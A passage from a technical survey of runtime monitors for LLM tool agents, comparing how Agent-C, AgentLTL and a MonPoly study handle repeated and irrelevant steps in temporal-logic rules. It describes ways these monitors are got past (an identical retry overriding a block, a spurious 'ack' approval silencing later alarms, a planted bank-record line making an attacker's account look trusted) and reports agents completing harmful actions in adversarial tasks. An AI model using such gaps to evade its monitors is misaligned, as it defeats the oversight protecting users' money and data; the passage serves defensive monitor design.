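The shop can use X-free formulas for rules about order and counters for rules about number. Elkoussy and Perez similarly use separate layers for the order of calls and for how often the agent makes each call, so that one kind of error doesn't hide another in an agent's score. In a monitor, this separation also means that adjacent duplicates in the log can't affect the ordering rules, and only the counters need identifiers.

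For the refund agent, the specification could look like this.

| Rule | X-free part | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | ¬lookup W verify | none |
| R2 | G(first_send → ((first_send ∨ noop) S approve)) | shared with R3 |
| R3 | ¬first_send W approve | payments per approval, at most one |
| R4 | none | failed attempts in a row, at most three |
| R5 | G(open → ((open ∨ lookup ∨ noop) W close)) | none |

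The formula for R2 allows only idle steps and other new refunds between an approval and a refund. It accepts a second refund directly after the first, but R3's counter rejects that refund if it has no approval of its own. Both formulas use `first_send` instead of `refund` so that the agent can look up the order after a timeout and then resend the request. With `refund`, that lookup would violate R2.

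R3's counter should count payments, not attempts. If the monitor blocks an unapproved refund, no money moves, but the attempt remains in the log. Ferrando points out that a monitor reading attempts then stays in its "violated" state and, if it blocks every call in that state, also rejects later refunds that are approved. A better gate checks whether the proposed call would break the rule when added to the payments already made.

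This works only if the gate handles one refund at a time. If the agent sends two refunds in parallel on one approval, neither has completed when the gate checks the other, and both pass. Xu and colleagues prevent this by reserving the approval before the call runs, in an operation that can succeed only once. After a timeout, the approval stays reserved and the agent resends the request with the same key, so the counter includes payments that may still go through. The gate should release the approval only if the payment service confirms that the refund has permanently failed.

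R4 needs a different identifier because four failed attempts at one refund share an idempotency key, so a counter of distinct keys would stay at one. Each attempt therefore needs its own number in the log, which also lets the monitor ignore a failure that the logging software recorded twice. Resends inside the payment software may not appear in the agent's log. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, for example, the company's client libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically.

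In the refund agent's original seven-step trace, two refund calls with the same letter followed one approval. Under the split specification, the monitor allows step 7 if it has the same key as step 6, because the service will pay at most once. If step 7 has a new key, R3's counter blocks it before any money moves.

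## How current monitoring languages for LLM agents treat repeated steps

Published monitoring systems differ in how much of the refund agent's split specification they could express. Agent-C has no operator for "next" but can distinguish one refund from two. AgentLTL has separate predicates for the order and the number of calls. A study using the monitor MonPoly relies on approval rules that ignore repetition, even for payments. All three systems build their traces from tool calls, so a thought is never a separate step. Most of the remaining no-ops are calls to tools that a rule doesn't mention.

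### Order without adjacency in Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce rules on τ-bench. Agent-C's language has five predicates, all of which can also put conditions on the arguments of the calls. In the table, P and Q are tools.

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | Some call to P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, Q) | Every call to P has an earlier call to Q |
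| After(P, Q) | Every call to P has a later call to Q |
| Seq(P, Q) | Some call to P has a later call to Q |

R1 is written as Before(lookup, verify). The words "earlier" and "later" allow any number of steps in between, so Seq(approve, refund) doesn't require the refund to come directly after the approval. Kamath and colleagues call the language next-free because no combination of its predicates can refer to the step immediately before or after another, so it can't express R2.

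In ordinary LTL, a formula without X or Y is stutter-invariant. Here, such a formula may not be, because "earlier" and "later" exclude the current step. Seq(refund, refund) is true when the agent makes at least two refund calls, so its negation means "at most one refund". The negation accepts {refund} but rejects {refund}{refund}. Bollig's strict until causes the same problem.

Suppose a specification mentions only tool names, not arguments. Then each predicate depends only on where the first and last calls to each tool are:

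- Before(P, Q) is true if the agent never calls P, or if the first Q comes before the first P.
- After(P, Q) is true if the agent never calls P, or if the last Q comes after the last P.
- Seq(P, Q) is true if the first P comes before the last Q.

Duplicating a step never changes the order of calls to different tools. It can only turn a tool's single call into two, so its first and last calls are no longer the same call. Such a specification can therefore be stutter-sensitive only if it contains a Seq that names the same tool twice.

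It also can't count beyond two. R3, which requires a separate approval for each refund, is true of the first trace below and false of the second:

- {approve}{refund}{approve}{refund}
- {approve}{refund}{refund}{approve}{refund}

In both traces, the first approval, first refund, last approval and last refund occur in that order. No specification that uses only tool names can distinguish the two traces.

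Arguments remove this limit. If every refund call includes the identifier of its approval, R3 becomes

Before(refund(approval = a), True, approve(id = b), a == b) ∧ ¬Seq(refund(approval = a), True, refund(approval = b), a == b).

The first part of the rule requires an earlier approval with the right identifier, and the second forbids two refunds with the same identifier. The second part also blocks a harmless resend after a timeout. To allow the resend, whoever writes the rule can add the idempotency key to both refund calls and forbid them from sharing an approval only when their keys differ. The rule is then stutter-invariant over letters that include the arguments, because a copied call has the same key as the original.

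### How Agent-C's guarantee depends on no-ops

Before a call runs, Agent-C tentatively adds it to the trace and uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, to check whether any continuation would satisfy the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. Discarded calls don't stay in the trace, so an agent that proposes a forbidden refund ten times adds no repeated steps.

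If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it adds its error-message call instead. Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that obeys the rules still obeys them after Agent-C adds a call. For the error call, they rely on the fact that the specification never mentions this tool. This works because all five predicates are no-op-insensitive. A call to an unmentioned tool doesn't change which relevant calls occur or their order.

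The paper notes that one could extend the language with predicates for the next and previous steps. This part of the proof would then fail, because the error call can come between an approval and its refund.

### Status checks and repeated calls in τ-bench

τ-bench's retail policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes the database. To make confirmations visible in the trace, Kamath and colleagues add a tool that records them and does nothing else. Their rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier confirmation for that order. Since a confirmation never expires, this condition alone would permit any number of cancellations.

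A second condition prevents repeats by requiring the order's status to be "pending" just before the call. A successful cancellation changes the status to "cancelled", so a second one would have a different letter from the first and break the rule. If a cancellation fails, the status stays "pending" and the agent may try again. But the status also stays "pending" while a request is still running, so this check can miss the delayed duplicates that Li measured.

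The policy also says that the agent may call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once. A rule writer could forbid two calls on the same order with ¬Seq, or check the order's status, which changes when the agent modifies the items. The instructions Kamath and colleagues give LLMs for writing specifications don't allow tool outputs inside a Seq, so a failed call would use up the only permitted attempt under the first version but not under the second.

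With Agent-C, all five models that Kamath and colleagues tested followed the policy in every task. The design nearly guarantees this result because it blocks any call that breaks a formal rule. The tests included 34 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user pushed for something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 23.5% of the adversarial retail tasks and completed the harmful action in 29.4%.

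Agent-C's effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, completed 25.5% of retail tasks without violating the policy when unrestricted and 53.3% with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 76.5% to 80.5%. So blocking calls didn't simply leave the agents stuck, although it raised Qwen3-32B's average time per task across retail and airline from 333 seconds to 480.

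### Order and number in AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez combine the LTL operators, including X, with ready-made predicates about tool calls. Most of their benchmark's rules use these predicates directly.

| Predicate | Meaning | Ignores duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| Before(s, t) | The first call to s comes before the first call to t | yes |
| BranchCalled(s, t) | The agent calls s and never calls t | yes |
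| InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ) | Calls to these tools occur in this order, possibly with others in between | only if the list never names a tool twice in a row |
| InstanceBefore(s, n, t, m) | The nth call to s comes before the mth call to t | not in general |
| CalledN(t, n, =) | The agent calls t exactly n times | no |
| WithinSteps(s, t, k) | A call to t comes at most k steps after the first call to s | no |

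All of these except WithinSteps ignore calls to tools they don't mention. WithinSteps counts every call, so an unrelated lookup can push t past the limit.

`Before` differs slightly from the predicate of the same name in Agent-C. It takes its arguments in the opposite order, and it is false unless the agent calls both tools. `Before(verify, lookup)` therefore rejects a run in which the customer passes the identity check and leaves before the agent calls `lookup`. R1 accepts this run, so R1 translates to `Before(verify, lookup) ∨ ¬Called(lookup)`.

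X has little effect on the built-in predicates because, under the paper's formal definitions, they always refer to the whole trace, whatever the current position. For example, if the agent makes a refund call anywhere in the run, X Called(refund) is true at every step but the last. Only user-defined predicates can refer to the current step. A rule such as R2 needs these predicates, and X then makes the rule sensitive to repetition in the usual way.

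The benchmark gives agents arithmetic tools and tasks such as processing every number in a list. For each task, a program produces the correct sequence of calls and derives six layers of rules from it. The layers cover the choice between branches, arguments given in the prompt, the overall sequence, the order of pairs of calls, the number of calls and exact arguments. An agent's compliance score is the weighted share of rules it satisfies.

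The sequence layer tests minimum counts as well as order. In one task, the correct run calls tool a, then tool b once for each of three numbers, then tool d. The rule for this task, InOrder(a, b, b, b, d), requires at least three calls to b. A run that skips one of the numbers violates the rule, but it passes if the log duplicates one of the two remaining b calls. The count layer can't correct this error, because the duplicate also brings the number of b calls to three.

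Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs each. For four of the models, the table shows the share of checks they passed without enforcement and how often their final answers were correct.

| Model | Sequence | Number of calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 87.2% | 32.5% |

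The models usually made the right number of calls but often in the wrong order, apparently in part because they sent calls in parallel that should have run one after another. X-free rules can catch these ordering errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely followed the prescribed sequence, yet nearly all its answers were correct.

The score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that combined compliance, correct answers and similarity to the correct sequence. Before training, the model often cycled through tools without making progress. After training, its average number of calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%.

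Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had nearly eliminated loops in Qwen3-8B with almost no gain in success. The two results are compatible because Elkoussy and Perez also rewarded correct order and correct answers. On shorter test tasks, accuracy rose by 34 to 63 percentage points while the number of calls barely changed, so less repetition can't explain the whole improvement.

### When a second attempt overrides the monitor

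AgentLTL can also block calls while the agent is running. In its block-and-warn mode, it blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the agent a warning. If the agent's next call has the same tool name and exactly the same arguments, AgentLTL treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.

Let x be a forbidden call and y any other call.

| The agent proposes | What happens to x |
|---|---|
| x | blocked |
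| x, x | blocked, then executed |
| x, y, x | blocked both times |

The decision to run a call is therefore stutter-sensitive over the sequence of proposals, even if the rule itself is stutter-invariant. The decision also depends on no-ops, since a harmless lookup between the two attempts cancels the override.

This seems unsafe for a rule about payments. An agent in a loop may propose the same call again without considering the warning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents proposed repeated calls about as often after a blocker started refusing them as before. Software that automatically resends rejected calls would override every warning.

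Elkoussy and Perez report that their agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, for example from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It slightly reduced the scores of Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, the two models that scored highest without it.

Their soft-block mode never accepts an identical retry, but it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. This mode gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three of the seven models, probably because the agent can't recover once the run ends. For irreversible actions, it might be better to refuse every attempt without ending the run. Their paper warns that stopping halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

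### Approval rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues checked approval rules on recorded runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in content the agent reads, such as emails. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but lead up to a harmful final step.

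The study used MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. This logic adds variables to MTL, so a rule can require an approval for the same file or customer as the action. All five general rules have the form

G(risky → O approve),

where O φ ("once") is short for true S φ and means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. The rules differ in what counts as risky: destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or operating and configuring devices.

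Since these formulas contain neither X nor Y, they are stutter-invariant. They are also no-op-insensitive, because a step that is neither risky nor an approval can't break the rule or change whether an approval has occurred. Kekatos and colleagues use this to simplify the logs. For example, one STAC chain consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. They drop the first two calls, so MonPoly receives only an approval followed by a destructive action. They justify this by noting that an unbounded "once" doesn't depend on the number of empty steps in between. The same filter could change the verdict on R2.

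Ignoring repetition suits some of the five rules better than others. Once a user has approved deleting a file, deleting it a second time usually does no further harm, but a second transfer to the same payee does. The rule for moving money accepts {approve}{transfer}{transfer}, so a payment limit needs the form of R3.

A single false approval can also disable these rules for the rest of a run. The study's software identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", for "acknowledge". Because "slack" contains "ack", the software counted adding or removing a Slack user as an approval. This happened in 595 calls, each of which suppressed every later alarm in its run. After the correction, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. Under R3, the first refund would have used up a false approval, so the next refund would have raised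 an alarm.

### Why missing approvals mattered more than the logic

The five rules together flagged the harmful final step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8%. On AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of its 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC chains with their own program, with MonPoly, with a formally verified version of MonPoly and with DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm. All four flagged 347 chains, so using a different monitor wouldn't have helped.

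The false alarms occurred because the benchmarks record no approval steps. O approve is therefore always false, and G(risky → O approve) reduces to G ¬risky. The monitor raises an alarm at the first risky action, whatever came before it. Since legitimate banking tasks also move money, the rule can't distinguish them from attacks.

Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve an action that the agent proposes later. Better log processing could not have recovered approvals from these runs. Kekatos and colleagues searched user messages for approvals in τ-bench, where the agent must ask before it changes the database.

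| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the action that needs it | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The verdict on G ¬risky depends only on whether a risky action occurs, so runs on the two attack benchmarks can't show whether a monitor handles one approval and two payments correctly. τ-bench includes approvals but doesn't label attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

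### Rules that depend on earlier data

Some rules can use facts that the benchmarks do record. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an attacker typically asks for a transfer to an account that has never appeared in the customer's transactions. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tested the rule

G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)),

which permits a transfer only if the payee p appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. Compared with the general rule about moving money, alarms on harmless runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The new rule has the same form as the approval rules, so it ignores duplicates and no-ops too.

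The alarm depends on the monitor reading genuine data. When one line inserted into the agent's input named the attacker's account in the format of a bank record, the account looked familiar and the alarm disappeared in 94.0% of the runs that the rule had flagged. In the terms used for faulty logs, the attacker inserts a step that makes a violating trace satisfy the rule. Only permissive properties are safe from this, and a rule that requires an earlier event isn't permissive.

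The proposed solution is to trust an account only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent actually made. None of the planted lines tested passed this check, and the rule raised the same alarms as before on the original runs.

The published formula for the check uses the "next" operator, so the result must come directly after the lookup. Duplicate steps don't affect the check as long as a lookup and its result are always separate steps, but a no-op between them does. If the logging software recorded a thought there, the monitor would treat a genuine payee as unknown and raise a false alarm. Parallel lookups could have the same effect, because their results might not directly follow the matching calls. In words, the authors only require the result to answer an outstanding lookup, not to follow it directly. Matching results to lookups by call identifier would express this condition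 without "next".

### Tests with duplicated and irrelevant events

None of these three systems seems to explicitly require its rules to be stutter-invariant. Kamath and colleagues call Agent-C next-free only to describe what the language can express, and Elkoussy and Perez include the next operator, X. Kekatos and colleagues come closest to such a requirement in their tests, where they altered traces in six ways and checked MonPoly's verdicts. The verdict had to stay the same after two of these changes, duplicating an event and inserting an irrelevant one. MonPoly gave the expected answer in all 780 tests.

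The authors wrote the traces to match the rules, which cover building controls, smart locks and time limits. They present the result as a check of the software, not as evidence about real agents. None of the rules contains a "previous" or "next" operator, so the invariance theorem already predicts the result for the two rules without time limits.

The rule most likely to fail was a rate limit that raises an alarm at a device's third operation within six hours. It passes because each operation in the log has its own number and the formula counts the distinct numbers in the window, so a copied entry doesn't change the count. The refund agent's counters use identifiers in the same way.

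A test suite for payment rules would also need duplicates with a new identifier. Such a duplicate represents a second payment on the same approval, so a correct monitor for R3 should change its verdict to "violated".

### Rule forms compared

The table classifies the main forms of rule in these systems, along with the call counter from Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent. The classification assumes one call per step. A no-op here is a step that the rule doesn't mention, and a duplicate is an exact copy of a step, including its arguments and identifiers.

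| Rule form | System | Ignores duplicates | Ignores no-ops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call to P has an earlier call to a different tool Q | Agent-C | yes | yes |
| At most one call to P: ¬Seq(P, P) | Agent-C | no | yes |
| No two refunds share an approval but have different keys | Agent-C, with the arguments suggested above | yes | yes |
| The first call to s comes before the first call to t | AgentLTL | yes | yes |
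| InOrder with the same tool twice in a row | AgentLTL | no | yes |
| Exactly n calls to t | AgentLTL | no | yes |
| A call to t within k steps | AgentLTL | no | no |
| A blocked call runs if the agent repeats it at once | AgentLTL's block-and-warn mode | no | no |
| At most two calls to t: G(Cnt(t) ≤ 2) | ContrAgent | no | yes |
| A risky action needs some earlier approval | MonPoly study | yes | yes |
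| A trusted result comes directly after its lookup | MonPoly study | yes | no |
| Fewer than three numbered operations in six hours | MonPoly study | yes | yes |
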